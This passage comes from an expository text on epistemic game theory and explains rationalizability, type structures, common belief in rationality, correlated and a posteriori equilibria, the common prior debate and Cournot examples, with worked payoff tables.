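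Bernheim describes one player's view of a game with a *system of beliefs*, which takes a list of players and gives a set of strategies for the last player on the list. When A plays B, A's system gives the strategies that A thinks B might choose for the list (B), the strategies that A thinks B might expect A to choose for (B, A), and so on for longer lists. No list starts with A or names the same player twice in a row, because Bernheim sees no meaning in a player's conjecture about their own conjecture.

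The system is *consistent* if each strategy in each set is a best reply to some belief about the sets one step further along. A strategy is rationalizable for A if it is a best reply to some belief about the (B) set of a consistent system. In the game with sixteen outcomes, the system that justifies a1 assigns {b3}, {a3}, {b1} and {a1} to the first four lists and then repeats them. Bernheim requires independent beliefs at every step, and dropping that requirement gives R.

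These sets show which choices a player thinks possible, but not how likely each choice is or which belief goes with it. Dekel and Siniscalchi (2015), in *Epistemic Game Theory*, use a coordination game to explain why the pairing matters. Two players each choose H or T and want to match. Player 1 thinks player 2 is equally likely to choose H or T, and equally likely to be certain that player 1 will choose H or certain that player 1 will choose T. This doesn't determine whether player 1 thinks player 2 is rational, because player 1 might think that player 2 always chooses what he expects from player 1, or always the opposite. A full account therefore needs player 1's joint belief about player 2's choice and belief.

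### Type structures

A *type structure*, which John Harsanyi introduced in 1967, represents these joint beliefs. It gives each player i a set of types T_i, and gives each type a probability distribution over S_-i × T_-i, the opponents' strategies and types. Since the opponents' types have beliefs of their own, a few types can encode an infinite hierarchy of beliefs. In interim correlated rationalizability, discussed earlier, types also carried information about payoffs. Here everyone knows the payoffs, so a type describes only a player's beliefs about the others.

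The following types fit the game of sixteen outcomes. Player A has types x1 to x4, and player B has types y1 to y3. Each type is certain that the opponent plays one particular strategy and has one particular type.

| Type | Certain that the opponent plays | Certain that the opponent's type is | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| **x1** | b3 | y3 | a1 |
| **x2** | b2 | y2 | a2 |
| **x3** | b1 | y1 | a3 |
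| **x4** | b4 | y2 | a4 |
| **y1** | a1 | x1 | b1 |
| **y2** | a2 | x2 | b2 |
| **y3** | a3 | x3 | b3 |

A type does not determine a player's strategy. A player of type x1 could choose a4, though this would be a mistake. We call a strategy and a type a *rational pair* if the strategy is a best reply to the type's belief about the opponents' strategies.

A type *believes* an event if it gives the event probability one. Elimination begins with all the rational pairs, and each round removes every pair whose type does not believe that the opponents' pairs are among those still left. The pairs that survive every round are those consistent with belief in rationality at every level, and they form the event *rationality and common belief in rationality*, or RCBR.

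The rational pairs in the table match each type with its best reply. Type x4 is certain that B has type y2 and plays b4, but y2's best reply is b2. So x4 does not believe that B is rational, and we remove (a4, x4). Every other type is certain of a rational pair that remains, so we remove no other pairs, and the remaining strategies are those in R.

Both conditions in RCBR, rationality and common belief in rationality, are necessary. Type x1 believes in rationality at every level, but the pair (a4, x1) is not rational, because a1 is x1's only best reply. Common belief in rationality restricts only what players believe, as Dekel and Siniscalchi point out, so it limits what they do only if they are also rational.

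### The characterisation theorem

The theorem that links these beliefs to R has two parts:

- In every type structure, any strategy that a player can choose under RCBR is in R.
- For every finite game, there is a type structure in which players can choose every strategy in R under RCBR.

To prove the first part, let Q_i be the set of strategies that player i can choose under RCBR. Take any s_i in Q_i and a type t_i such that the pair (s_i, t_i) is in RCBR. For each round of removal, t_i is certain that the opponents' pairs survive it. A belief that gives probability one to each of countably many events also gives probability one to their intersection, so t_i is certain that the opponents' pairs are in RCBR, and therefore that the opponents play strategies in Q_-i. Since s_i is a best reply to this belief, Q is a best reply set and lies inside R.

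For the second part, each strategy s_i in R_i is a best reply to some belief μ about R_-i. We choose one such belief for each s_i and give player i one type per strategy in R_i. The type for s_i assigns each joint strategy s_-i the probability μ(s_-i), and is certain that each opponent has the type for the strategy they play. Each strategy is rational when paired with its own type, and every type is certain that the opponents' strategies are paired this way. So all these pairs are in RCBR, and they include every strategy in R.

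Brandenburger and Dekel credit the formal proofs to Tan and Werlang in 1984 and Bernheim in 1985. In *The Bayesian Foundations of Solution Concepts of Games*, Tan and Werlang (1988) work with complete hierarchies of beliefs. They also show that Bernheim and Pearce's original concept requires, in addition to rationality, that everyone believe that players treat their opponents' choices as independent, believe that everyone believes this, and so on.

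Dekel and Siniscalchi think a theory should use only beliefs that we could measure in principle, for example by offering player 1 bets on player 2's strategy, and then offering player 2 bets on both player 1's strategy and player 1's bets. This is difficult in practice because the bets change the payoffs, which may change what the players expect. If we did know a player's whole hierarchy of beliefs, we could work out the player's best replies directly and would not need the theorem. The theorem is useful for working out what can happen when we know only that the beliefs meet certain conditions.

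A player can also choose a strategy in R by accident or for an unrelated reason, so the choice does not show that the player reasoned this way. If we have the payoffs right, a choice outside R shows that the player was not rational or doubted the others' rationality at some level.

### How many levels of belief does each round need?

Rationality with k levels of belief in rationality corresponds to k + 1 applications of ρ. With no levels of belief, a rational player chooses a best reply to some belief about S, so the chosen strategy is in ρ(S). If rational players with k - 1 levels always choose strategies in ρ^k(S), then a rational player with k levels, who is certain that the opponents are such players, chooses a best reply in ρ^(k+1)(S).

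The converse holds too. Any strategy in ρ^(k+1)(S) is a best reply to some belief over opponents' strategies in ρ^k(S), each strategy in ρ^k(S) is a best reply to some belief over those in ρ^(k-1)(S), and so on down to S. If we create a type for each step, we get one with k levels of belief in rationality that can rationally choose the original strategy. In the table, a4 survives one application of ρ, and type x4 can rationally choose it without believing that B is rational.

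In a finite game, finitely many levels are therefore enough to leave only R. In the halving game, no finite number is enough, and only common belief leaves just 0.

Bernheim proves that when strategy sets are compact and payoffs continuous, enough levels of consistent beliefs bring every choice as close as we like to a rationalizable one. But he doubts that real players check enough levels for this result to be useful in practice.

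### Why a type structure can give a smaller set

The types x1, x3, y1 and y3 from the table refer only to one another, so they form a type structure on their own, with two types for each player. Each type has a single best reply and is certain that the opponent chooses rationally, so the strategy pairs consistent with RCBR are {a1, a3} × {b1, b3}. If we keep only x2 and y2, the only pair consistent with RCBR is the Nash equilibrium (a2, b2).

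The smaller structures leave out some beliefs, and everyone takes for granted that nobody holds those beliefs. In the structure with two types each, nobody thinks that b1 and b3 are equally likely, which is the kind of belief that would make a2 a best reply for A.

Friedenberg and Keisler (2020), in *Iterated Dominance Revisited*, treat the type structure as part of the situation the players face. If the players rule out certain beliefs, a strategy that depends on those beliefs is not a prediction for them, even if it is in R. An analyst who does not know which beliefs the players rule out must allow for every type structure, and so for all of R.

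Theorists can also choose the restriction deliberately. Liu (2024) shows that adding a particular restriction to common belief in rationality gives the predictions of the cognitive hierarchy model in nearly all games with simultaneous choices. In that model, players differ in how many steps they reason.

Obtaining R from the players' own point of view requires a rich enough type structure. One richness condition is *completeness*, which means that each possible belief about the opponents' strategies and types is held by some type. If the type sets are also compact and beliefs vary continuously with types, the strategies consistent with RCBR are exactly those in R.

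Friedenberg and Keisler prove that completeness alone does not guarantee that RCBR can occur. For every finite two-player game in which no strategy is a best reply to all beliefs, including the game of sixteen outcomes, they construct a complete type structure in which RCBR never occurs. Each type in it is an infinite list of whole numbers, and the second number limits how many levels of belief in rationality the type can hold. For every level, some type reaches it, but each type's limit is finite, so no type reaches all levels.

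Similarly, in Apt's infinite game, the extra strategy x survives every finite round, but no single belief justifies it at all levels. The payoffs make RCBR impossible in that game, whereas in Friedenberg and Keisler's examples the cause is the choice of type structure, which shows that compactness and continuity are substantive assumptions. Friedenberg and Keisler's result does not affect the second part of the theorem, because the type structure in its proof is finite.

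### Which sets can occur under RCBR?

The proof of the first part shows that the strategies under RCBR always form a best reply set, but not every best reply set can occur. Suppose that Ann chooses U or D, Bob chooses L or R, and Bob is indifferent between all outcomes. Ann gets 1 from U whatever Bob chooses, while D gives her 1 against L and 0 against R. Then {U} × {L} is a best reply set, but it cannot occur, because a type of Ann that is certain of L also has D as a best reply, and RCBR allows her to choose it.

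Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler therefore include a *maximality condition* in their definition of a best-response set in *Fixed Points in Epistemic Game Theory*. For each strategy s_i in Q_i, there must be a belief about Q_-i to which s_i is a best reply and whose best replies are all in Q_i. Pearce told one of them that he knew of this condition in 1984 but left it out to keep his definition simple. Dekel and Siniscalchi call a set that meets the condition a *full* best reply set.

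Full best reply sets are exactly the sets that can occur under RCBR in some type structure. If Q occurs, each of its strategies is paired with some type, and all of that type's best replies are also in Q. Conversely, if Q is full, we can give each strategy a type with the belief that the definition provides, as in the second part of the theorem.

The set {a1, a3} × {b1, b3} is full, because each strategy in it is the only best reply for a player who is certain that the opponent will play a particular strategy in the set. It is not a fixed point of ρ, because ρ adds every strategy that is a best reply to some belief about the set, including a2 and b2. A full set needs to include only the best replies to the beliefs that its types hold.

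Brandenburger and colleagues show that full best reply sets are the fixed points of a different map, Φ. Given a set Q, Φ keeps each strategy in Q that is a best reply to some belief about Q. For each strategy kept, it then picks a belief that justifies that strategy and as few others as possible, and adds all the best replies to that belief.

Φ is not monotone, because enlarging Q can make Φ(Q) smaller. In Ann and Bob's game, if Q is {U} × {L}, Ann must be certain of L, which justifies D as well as U. Bob is indifferent between L and R, so Φ(Q) is {U, D} × {L, R}. If Q is instead {U} × {L, R}, Ann can give R some probability, which makes U her only best reply, so Φ(Q) is {U} × {L, R}.

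Tarski's theorem therefore does not apply to Φ, but Φ still has a largest fixed point. No best reply set is larger than R, and R is a full best reply set because every best reply to a belief about R is in ρ(R) = R.

### Knowledge and belief with probability one

Bernheim states his premises in terms of common knowledge, and Tan and Werlang also use the word "knowledge". But under Tan and Werlang's definition, a player knows that the others are rational if the player assigns probability zero to irrational choices by them. This is belief with probability one, which can be false.

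In the standard model of knowledge, which Robert Aumann introduced to game theory, each player's information narrows the possible states of the world to a set that includes the actual one. A player knows an event if it is true in every state in that set, so whatever a player knows is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) gives an example in which Bob's information leaves four states possible. An event is true in three of them and false in the fourth, to which Bob assigns probability zero. He believes the event with probability one but does not know it, and he is wrong if the fourth state is the actual one.

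The characterisation theorem needs only belief with probability one. Its proof doesn't assume that players' beliefs are true, so rationality is a separate assumption. Common knowledge of rationality would already imply that the players are rational.

Requiring players to know, not just believe, that the others are rational does not make the set smaller. Brandenburger and Dekel imagine a mediator who picks a combination of strategies in R and privately recommends to each player their part of it. Each player holds a belief about the others' recommendations that makes following their own a best reply. Following the recommendation is rational whatever the mediator picks, so the players' rationality can be common knowledge, and any strategy in R may occur. If the mediator picks (a1, b1) in the game of sixteen outcomes, A may be wrongly certain that B will play b3 but still know that B is rational.

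*Rationality and Knowledge in Game Theory* raises a difficulty with common knowledge. Defining common knowledge requires a model of the possible states and of each player's information, and the players must have common knowledge of that model too. A type structure has the same difficulty, since it assumes that the players agree on which types are possible. This matters less to an analyst using R, because R contains every strategy that can occur under RCBR in any type structure.

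## How is the set related to Nash and correlated equilibrium?

Every strategy that a player can use in a Nash equilibrium belongs to R. Given any Nash equilibrium, let B_i be the set of pure strategies player i plays with positive probability. Each strategy in B_i is a best reply to the opponents' mixed strategies, since otherwise player i would gain by moving probability to a better one. The opponents' mixed strategies give positive probability only to strategies in B_-i. So B_1 × ... × B_n is a best reply set and therefore lies inside R. The beliefs in this argument are independent, so equilibrium strategies are also independently rationalizable.

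Robert Aumann introduced a broader kind of equilibrium in 1974. Suppose a mediator draws a combination of strategies from a probability distribution p that everyone knows, and tells each player only their own part of it. The distribution p is a *correlated equilibrium* if no player can gain by disobeying while the others obey. For every player i, recommended strategy s_i and alternative t_i, this requires

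Σ p(s_i, s_-i) · [u_i(s_i, s_-i) - u_i(t_i, s_-i)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over every s_-i in S_-i. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the recommendations are independent, so that hearing your own tells you nothing about the others'.

Aumann illustrates the difference with the game of chicken. Each cell gives the row player's payoff and then the column player's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
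| **Top** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Bottom** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the mediator recommends each outcome except (Bottom, Right) with probability 1/3. A row player who hears "Top" thinks Left and Right are equally likely, and expects 4 from Top and 3.5 from Bottom. A row player who hears "Bottom" is certain the column player will play Left, and expects 7 from Bottom and 6 from Top. The column player faces the same incentives, so both follow the recommendations and each gets 5 on average. In the game's mixed Nash equilibrium, each gets 4⅔ on average.

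The proof that correlated equilibrium strategies are in R is almost the same as for Nash equilibrium. Let B_i be the set of strategies that the mediator recommends to player i with positive probability. For each s_i in B_i, dividing the correlated equilibrium inequality by the total probability of s_i shows that s_i is a best reply to player i's belief after hearing s_i. That belief gives positive probability only to strategies in B_-i, so the sets B_i again form a best reply set.

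Every strategy played in a correlated equilibrium is correlated rationalizable, but it need not be independently rationalizable. In the three-player game from earlier, suppose the mediator tosses a fair coin to choose between (U, L, B) and (D, R, B). Players 1 and 2 each get 2 by obeying and would get 0 by disobeying. Player 3 believes that (U, L) and (D, R) are equally likely, and B is the best reply to that belief. Everyone therefore obeys, although D, R and B are not independently rationalizable.

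If we weaken correlated equilibrium a little, even R is too small. In a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, each player decides whether to commit to the mediator's plan before hearing a recommendation. Forges and Ray (2024), in *"Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies": Back to the roots*, discuss this example:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 4, 1 |
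| **Centre** | 1, 4 | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 7 |

Iterated strict dominance leaves only (Top, Left). But if the mediator picks one of the three diagonal outcomes at random, each player expects 4 from committing and at most 8/3 from choosing alone, so both commit. They would not obey if they could hear the recommendation first, because a row player told "Bottom" knows that the column player was told "Right" and would switch to Top.

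### Rationalizable strategies that no equilibrium uses

The converse fails in the game of sixteen outcomes, where (a2, b2) is the only correlated equilibrium. We can prove uniqueness with four of the inequalities. We write p_jk for the probability of (a_j, b_k). Since a4 and b4 are not in R, they have probability zero.

- A obeys a1 instead of playing a2 only if 2p_13 ≥ 5p_11 + p_12.
- B obeys b1 instead of playing b2 only if 2p_11 ≥ 5p_31 + p_21.
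- A obeys a3 instead of playing a2 only if 2p_31 ≥ 5p_33 + p_32.
- B obeys b3 instead of playing b2 only if 2p_33 ≥ 5p_13 + p_23.

So p_13 ≥ 2.5 p_11 ≥ 2.5² p_31 ≥ 2.5³ p_33 ≥ 2.5⁴ p_13. Since 2.5⁴ is about 39, this is possible only if all four corner probabilities are 0. The inequalities then imply that p_12, p_21, p_32 and p_23 are also 0, so (a2, b2) has probability 1.

Players could justify these same corners with a loop of four forecasts, each at least 5/7 certain. Each forecast is reasonable on its own, but no single probability distribution is consistent with all four.

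### What Nash equilibrium adds

A Nash equilibrium requires players to have correct beliefs about one another. If each player is rational, knows their own payoffs and knows what the others will choose, then their choices form a Nash equilibrium by definition. Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) start from this observation in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* and ask what happens when players are unsure of one another's choices. In their treatment, players do not randomize, and a player's mixed strategy represents the other players' uncertainty about what that player will choose. A player's *conjecture* is their belief about the opponents' strategies, and a player "knows" something if they give it probability one.

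With two players, the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium if each player knows the payoffs, the other's conjecture and that the other is rational. Suppose Colin gives positive probability to Rowena's strategy a. He knows her payoffs, her conjecture and that she is rational, so a must be a best reply to her conjecture. The same holds for every strategy of Colin's to which Rowena gives positive probability. Each conjecture, read as a mixed strategy, therefore gives positive probability only to best replies to the other.

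This requires only one level of belief in rationality, whereas R may require many. Nash equilibrium instead requires each player to know what the other expects, which is hard to learn. Aumann and Brandenburger suggest that a car buyer might know the salesman's statistics on how customers bargain, and so know his conjecture about her, but they don't put much weight on the example.

With three or more players, the theorem needs two stronger conditions. The players must have a *common prior*, meaning that their beliefs differ only because they have received different information, and their conjectures must be common knowledge. Aumann and Brandenburger show that no finite number of levels of knowledge about the conjectures is enough.

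They use a game to show that the common prior is necessary. Rowena and Colin each show heads or tails. Rowena wins 1 if the coins match, and Colin wins 1 if they differ. A third player, Matt, chooses between E, which gives him 2, and W, which gives him 3 if the coins match and 0 if they don't. Suppose that Rowena and Colin each think the other equally likely to show either side, and that both are certain Matt will choose W. Matt also thinks each coin equally likely to show either side, but he thinks the coins will match with probability 3/4, so his expected payoff from W is 2.25, more than the 2 he would get from E.

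All of this can be common knowledge among rational players, and any two players agree about the third. But the beliefs do not form a Nash equilibrium, because W yields only 1.5 against two independent coin flips. Beliefs of this kind can form the correlated-belief equilibrium that Tsakas defines.

These theorems concern what players believe and don't guarantee that anyone will play well. Rowena and Colin can hold equilibrium conjectures and still end up with any of the four combinations of coins. Dekel and Siniscalchi regard the results for three or more players as negative because the results show how demanding the assumptions behind equilibrium are.

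### Equilibria in which players disagree

The mediator's probabilities in a correlated equilibrium are the same for everyone. Aumann's 1974 framework also allows players to disagree about probabilities. Each player has a *prior* (a probability distribution over the possible states), receives information that rules out some states, and has a plan that specifies a strategy for each piece of information. The plans form a *subjective correlated equilibrium* if each player's plan maximises their expected payoff under their own prior, given the others' plans. If the priors are also identical, the equilibrium is *objective*, the kind described above.

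Brandenburger and Dekel use a small game to show that the subjective version allows too much.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 3, 0 | 1, 2 |
| **D** | 0, 4 | 0, 1 |

There are two states. Row learns which has occurred, and Column learns nothing. Beforehand, Row is sure that the first state will occur, while Column thinks the two are equally likely. Row plans to play U in the first state and D in the second, and Column plays L.

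Column expects 2 from L and 1.5 from R, so L is optimal. Row's plan is also optimal under Row's own prior, because Row gives the second state probability zero and so loses nothing by planning to play D there. But U strictly dominates D, and Column plays L only because Column expects Row to play D in that state.

An *a posteriori equilibrium* closes this gap. It specifies what each player would believe after every piece of information, including information with prior probability zero, and requires the player's strategy to be a best reply given each of those beliefs. Row must then play U in both states, so Column plays R. The only a posteriori equilibrium outcome is therefore (U, R), which is also the only profile in the set R. With a common prior the extra requirement has no effect, because if one player thinks an event is impossible, they all do, and nobody's choice depends on what would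 happen there.

### The equivalence with R

Brandenburger and Dekel's main result is that a posteriori equilibrium and correlated rationalizability are equivalent, which they state in terms of payoffs. A *correlated rationalizable payoff* for player i is the highest expected payoff that i can get against some belief about strategies in R_-i. An *interim payoff* is the payoff a player in an a posteriori equilibrium expects after receiving information but before the game is played. They prove (Proposition 2.1) that a list of payoffs, one for each player, consists of correlated rationalizable payoffs exactly when it gives the players' interim payoffs in some state of some a posteriori equilibrium.

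To prove the first direction, take a correlated rationalizable payoff v_i for each player, a belief μ_i that yields it, and a best reply â_i to that belief. Let the states be the combinations of strategies in R, and let a mediator recommend one, as before. After hearing â_i, player i holds belief μ_i about the others' recommendations. After hearing any other strategy in R_i, player i holds some belief about R_-i to which that strategy is a best reply. We can choose the beliefs this way because different players' beliefs need not be consistent with one another. Obeying is then a best reply after every recommendation, and when the mediator picks (â_1, ..., â_n), each player i expects v_i.

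Conversely, given any a posteriori equilibrium, let B_i contain every strategy that player i uses in at least one state. Each of these strategies is a best reply to i's belief in any state where i uses it, and that belief puts probability only on strategy profiles in B_-i. So B is a best reply set inside R, and every interim payoff is a correlated rationalizable payoff.

The strategies players can use in a posteriori equilibria are therefore exactly those in R. In the game with sixteen outcomes, A and B can each expect any payoff from 3 to 7. They can both expect 7 at once, even though their payoffs add up to at most 7 in every outcome in R.

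Brandenburger and Dekel show that common knowledge of rationality is enough to justify an equilibrium concept, but one that requires much less of players than the concepts economists usually apply. As Dekel and Siniscalchi explain, the proof moves any mistakes players make into their beliefs about which recommendations the others received, while everyone is right about which strategy follows each recommendation.

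Brandenburger and Dekel also identify three conditions under which an a posteriori equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. Any two players must agree about a third player, each player must treat the others' choices as independent whatever they learn, and no player's information may change their beliefs about the others. With two players, the first two conditions always hold, so only the third condition is needed.

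### Matching pennies and the common prior

In matching pennies, two players each show heads (H) or tails (T). Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the coins match, and player 2 wins 1 from player 1 if they differ.

For player 1 to obey both recommendations, we need p(H, H) ≥ p(H, T) and p(T, T) ≥ p(T, H). For player 2, we need p(T, H) ≥ p(H, H) and p(H, T) ≥ p(T, T). Together these give

p(H, H) ≥ p(H, T) ≥ p(T, T) ≥ p(T, H) ≥ p(H, H),

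so all four probabilities are 1/4. This is the only correlated equilibrium, and each player expects 0.

Yet every strategy is rationalizable. Player 1 may show heads, certain that player 2 will show heads, while player 2 shows heads, certain that player 1 will show tails. Each expects to win 1, although one player's gain is always the other's loss. Both expected payoffs can be interim payoffs in the same a posteriori equilibrium.

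A common prior rules this out. Aumann and Dreze (2008) show in *Rational Expectations in Games* that, with a common prior and rational players, the only payoff a player can expect in a two-person zero-sum game is the game's value, here 0. Each player can guarantee an expected payoff of at least 0 by playing an optimal mixed strategy, so a rational player never expects less. If either player sometimes expected more, the two players' average expectations under the common prior would sum to more than zero, which is impossible in a zero-sum game.

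By Aumann's 1987 theorem, if the players of a finite game have a common prior and are rational in every state, then the distribution of the strategies they choose is an objective correlated equilibrium. Whenever player i chooses s_i, it is at least as good as any alternative t_i given i's information. It is therefore at least as good on average over all such cases, weighted by the prior, and this is the inequality that defines a correlated equilibrium. Without a common prior, each player's choices still satisfy this inequality under their own probabilities, but there may be no single distribution p that satisfies it for everyone. Rationality then implies only that the players choose strategies in R.

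*Characterizing Solution Concepts in Terms of Common Knowledge of Rationality* (2016) orders the concepts by their assumptions about players' prior beliefs. Correlated rationalizability requires no common prior, correlated equilibrium requires one, and Nash equilibrium requires a common prior under which the players' choices are independent.

Dekel and Siniscalchi point out an implicit condition in Aumann's theorem. Suppose an outside observer thinks that the two coins in matching pennies will both show heads or both show tails, with equal probability. If neither player has private information, each thinks the other's coin is equally likely to show either side, so both are rational whatever they do. Their beliefs come from the observer's distribution, but that distribution is not a correlated equilibrium, since player 2 always loses under it. Aumann's model excludes this case because it treats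 a player's own choice as part of their information. When a model gives players no beliefs about their own choices, we must also require that a player's choice reveals nothing about the others beyond what the player already believes.

### Should theorists assume a common prior?

Aumann's main argument is that people with different information may reasonably hold different probabilities, but people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for doing so. He contrasts probabilities with tastes. We can sensibly ask an expert how likely something is, but not what our tastes should be, and we criticise people who let their wishes influence their estimates.

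He also argues that the theory predicts too little without the assumption. In this zero-sum game, the numbers are the row player's payoffs:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Centre** | -2 | 9 | -9 |
| **Bottom** | -2 | -9 | 9 |

Top guarantees the row player at least 1, and Left guarantees that the column player loses no more than 1. Aumann finds the case for (Top, Left) extremely compelling, and it is the only correlated equilibrium. But suppose both players avoid these strategies, and each thinks there is a 2/3 probability that the other's choice will suit them. Each then expects 9 × 2/3 - 9 × 1/3 = 3, more than the 2 they would get by switching to Top or Left. This is both a subjective correlated equilibrium and an a posteriori equilibrium, so all of these strategies are in R.

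Hanson (2006) defends common priors by asking where priors come from. If people think their priors differ for reasons unrelated to how likely the events are, they have no good reason to keep the difference. Bayesians who agree enough about the origins of their priors must therefore have the same priors.

The best objection to assuming a common prior is that there may never have been a time when the players had a prior. *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* argues that if Aumann's states only describe what players now believe about one another, the prior stage is meaningless, and so is the assumption that everyone shared a prior. If the stage is real, the paper argues, the theory is no longer purely Bayesian, contrary to Aumann's claim. *Rationality and Knowledge in Game Theory* raises a similar doubt and also expresses dissatisfaction with justifications of Nash equilibrium that rely on a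 common prior.

*How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information* (Bonanno and Nehring, 1996) restates the common prior assumption in terms of the beliefs that players hold. One way to do this uses bets. When beliefs concern events outside the players' control, the players have a common prior exactly when there is no bet that all of them would want to take. The two confident players in matching pennies fail this test, because both would want to raise the stakes.

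Such restatements give the assumption a meaning but do not make it true of any particular group. Aumann's comparison with expert advice works best when people can pool evidence about the subject. Two strangers playing a game once are uncertain about each other's reasoning and may have no shared evidence about it.

Finding out whether two players have a common prior would not be easy either. Lipman (2003) shows that in finite models, the assumption restricts any finite number of levels of beliefs about beliefs only by requiring the players to agree on which states are possible. Two players of matching pennies could therefore each expect to win nine times in ten, believe in each other's rationality through a hundred levels, and still have a common prior. Only the full infinite hierarchy of beliefs would rule out a common prior.

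## When does the set shrink to a sharp prediction?

In some games, R contains a single profile. That profile is then the game's only Nash equilibrium, so the extra assumptions behind Nash equilibrium make no difference. It is an equilibrium because R is a fixed point of ρ, which means each player's one remaining strategy is a best reply to the others' remaining strategies. There are no other equilibria because equilibrium strategies always belong to R. But a unique equilibrium does not guarantee that R contains a single profile, as the game of sixteen outcomes showed.

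### Competition in quantities

In Cournot competition, firms choose at the same time how much to produce. Suppose production costs nothing, each firm can produce up to 1, and the price is 1 - Q, where Q is total output. The price is negative if Q exceeds 1. A firm that produces q and expects its rivals to produce x in total has an expected profit of q(1 - q - x). Its best reply is (1 - x)/2, or 0 if x is above 1. This depends only on x, so for a given x the best reply is the same whether the firm's beliefs are correlated, independent or certain.

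With two firms, x lies between 0 and 1, so the first round leaves outputs in [0, 1/2]. The upper end is the monopoly output, a firm's best choice when its rival produces nothing. If the rival produces at most 1/2, the best reply is at least 1/4, which leaves [1/4, 1/2]. If the rival produces at least 1/4, the best reply is at most 3/8, which leaves [1/4, 3/8]. The next two rounds leave [5/16, 3/8] and [5/16, 11/32]. Each round halves the width of the interval, and 1/3 is the only output that survives every round.

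With three firms, the first round again leaves [0, 1/2], but each firm's two rivals can together produce anything from 0 to 1. The best replies to those totals include every output from 0 to 1/2, so the process stops. Bernheim shows the same result for any larger number of firms and any constant cost per unit below the highest price buyers would pay. Every output from 0 to the monopoly output is rationalizable, although the only equilibrium with three firms is for each to produce 1/4.

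The number of firms matters because each firm responds to the sum of its rivals' outputs. If each rival's output can lie anywhere in an interval of width w, the total output of n - 1 rivals can vary by (n - 1)w, and the best reply by half of that. With two firms the interval's width halves in each round, with three it stays the same, and with four or more it would grow if outputs could fall below 0.

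Bernheim concedes that extreme outputs rest on extreme and perhaps improbable conjectures. In the three-firm case, a firm can shut down because it is certain that each rival will produce 1/2. Each rival would produce 1/2 if it were certain that the other two firms would shut down.

### Larger markets with more buyers

Borgers and Janssen (1995), in *On the Dominance Solvability of Large Cournot Games*, report that Basu extended Bernheim's result to more general demand and cost functions. If enough firms serve a fixed group of buyers, every output up to the monopoly output survives. Borgers and Janssen ask what happens if the number of buyers grows in proportion to the number of firms.

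Suppose the price is 1 - Q/n, so that demand grows with the number of firms n, and producing q costs cq²/2. If a firm expects its rivals to produce y each on average, its best reply is

(n - (n - 1)y) / (cn + 2), or 0 if this is negative.

Each round therefore multiplies the width of the surviving interval by at most (n - 1)/(cn + 2). If c = 2, this factor is below 1/2 for any number of firms, so only one output survives. If c = 1/2, it is below 1 for up to five firms. With six firms it equals 1, and every output from 0 to 1.2 survives.

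Borgers and Janssen find that the outcome in large markets depends on the *cobweb process*, in which firms produce what would be most profitable at the previous period's price. In the example, an output of y per firm leads to (1 - y)/c in the next period, and the process settles down if c is above 1. They prove that, apart from borderline cases, each firm in a large enough market has a single surviving output if the cobweb process settles down from every starting point. If it doesn't, an interval of outputs survives however large the market becomes. In a large market a single firm barely affects the price, so a belief about rivals' output amounts to a belief about the price, and each round of elimination resembles a step of the cobweb process.

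### How fast best replies must contract

Bernheim gives a condition that covers other games too. Let f(s) be the profile of best replies to s, assuming each player has only one, and let d be the ordinary distance between two profiles. With n players, the condition is that for any two different profiles s and s',

d(f(s), f(s')) < d(s, s') / √(n - 1).

To see why, suppose that players are always certain of their opponents' strategies, and let w_i be the greatest distance between two of player i's surviving strategies. Those two strategies are best replies to two joint strategies of the opponents, and the squared distance between these joint strategies is at most the sum of w_j² over the opponents j. The condition then makes w_i² smaller than that sum divided by n - 1, unless the sum is zero. When we add these inequalities over all players, each w_j² appears n - 1 times on the right, which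 cancels the division by n - 1. If any w_i were positive, the sum of all the w_i² would therefore be smaller than itself. So every w_i is zero, and each player has only one surviving strategy.

Two-firm Cournot competition meets the condition because f halves every distance, and with two players any factor below 1 is enough. With three firms the factor would have to be below 0.71, and the condition fails because if all three raise their output by the same small amount, each best reply falls by that amount, so the distance doesn't shrink.

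Bernheim states the result for rationalizable strategies generally, but it can fail when beliefs are probabilistic. Suppose two players each name a number from 0 to 1. A player gets 1 for naming a tenth of the opponent's number and 0.9 for naming 0.9, and the payoff drops steeply to 0 around each of these points. If a player is certain of the opponent's number, the best reply is a tenth of it. This meets the condition, and only 0 survives when beliefs are certain. But a player who thinks 0 and 0.9 are equally likely gets about 0.5 from naming a tenth of either number and 0.9 from naming 0.9. Both 0 and 0.9 are therefore rationalizable.

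A result by Hervé Moulin, which Borgers and Janssen use, closes this gap for many economic models. Suppose each player chooses from a closed interval, and each player's payoff is continuous and rises to a single peak, then falls, as their own strategy increases. Then iterated strict dominance leaves exactly the strategies that can be justified by beliefs held with certainty. R lies between these two sets, so it equals both. The Cournot examples above have payoffs of this kind.

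Bernheim also considers games in which strategies vary continuously and best replies are unique and change smoothly. He shows that R contains a continuum of strategies if the game has more than one Nash equilibrium, if players who keep replying to one another's last choices can fail to approach an equilibrium, or if small departures from an equilibrium grow.

When each player chooses from an interval and has a continuous best reply, the best replies of a player who is certain of the opponents' strategies form an interval in every round. If two equilibria exist, each player's interval always contains both equilibrium strategies, and therefore everything between them. Instability has a similar effect. If three Cournot firms start at 0 and repeatedly best-reply to each other, they all switch to 1/2, then back to 0, and so on forever. Both outputs survive every round, so all the outputs in between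 do too.

Bernheim calls the requirements for a sharp prediction extremely demanding and expects multiplicity to be a severe problem. But games that satisfy his contraction condition by some margin still satisfy it after small changes, so sharp predictions do not occur only at special parameter values.

### Strategic complementarities

In one large class of games, a unique equilibrium is enough to shrink the set to a single strategy profile. Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, study games in which a player gains more from choosing a higher strategy when the others choose higher ones. If payoffs are smooth and each player's strategy is a single number, this means that ∂²u_i/∂s_i∂s_j is never negative for j ≠ i. Their examples include arms races, the adoption of new technology, and bank runs, in which withdrawing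 becomes more worthwhile as others withdraw.

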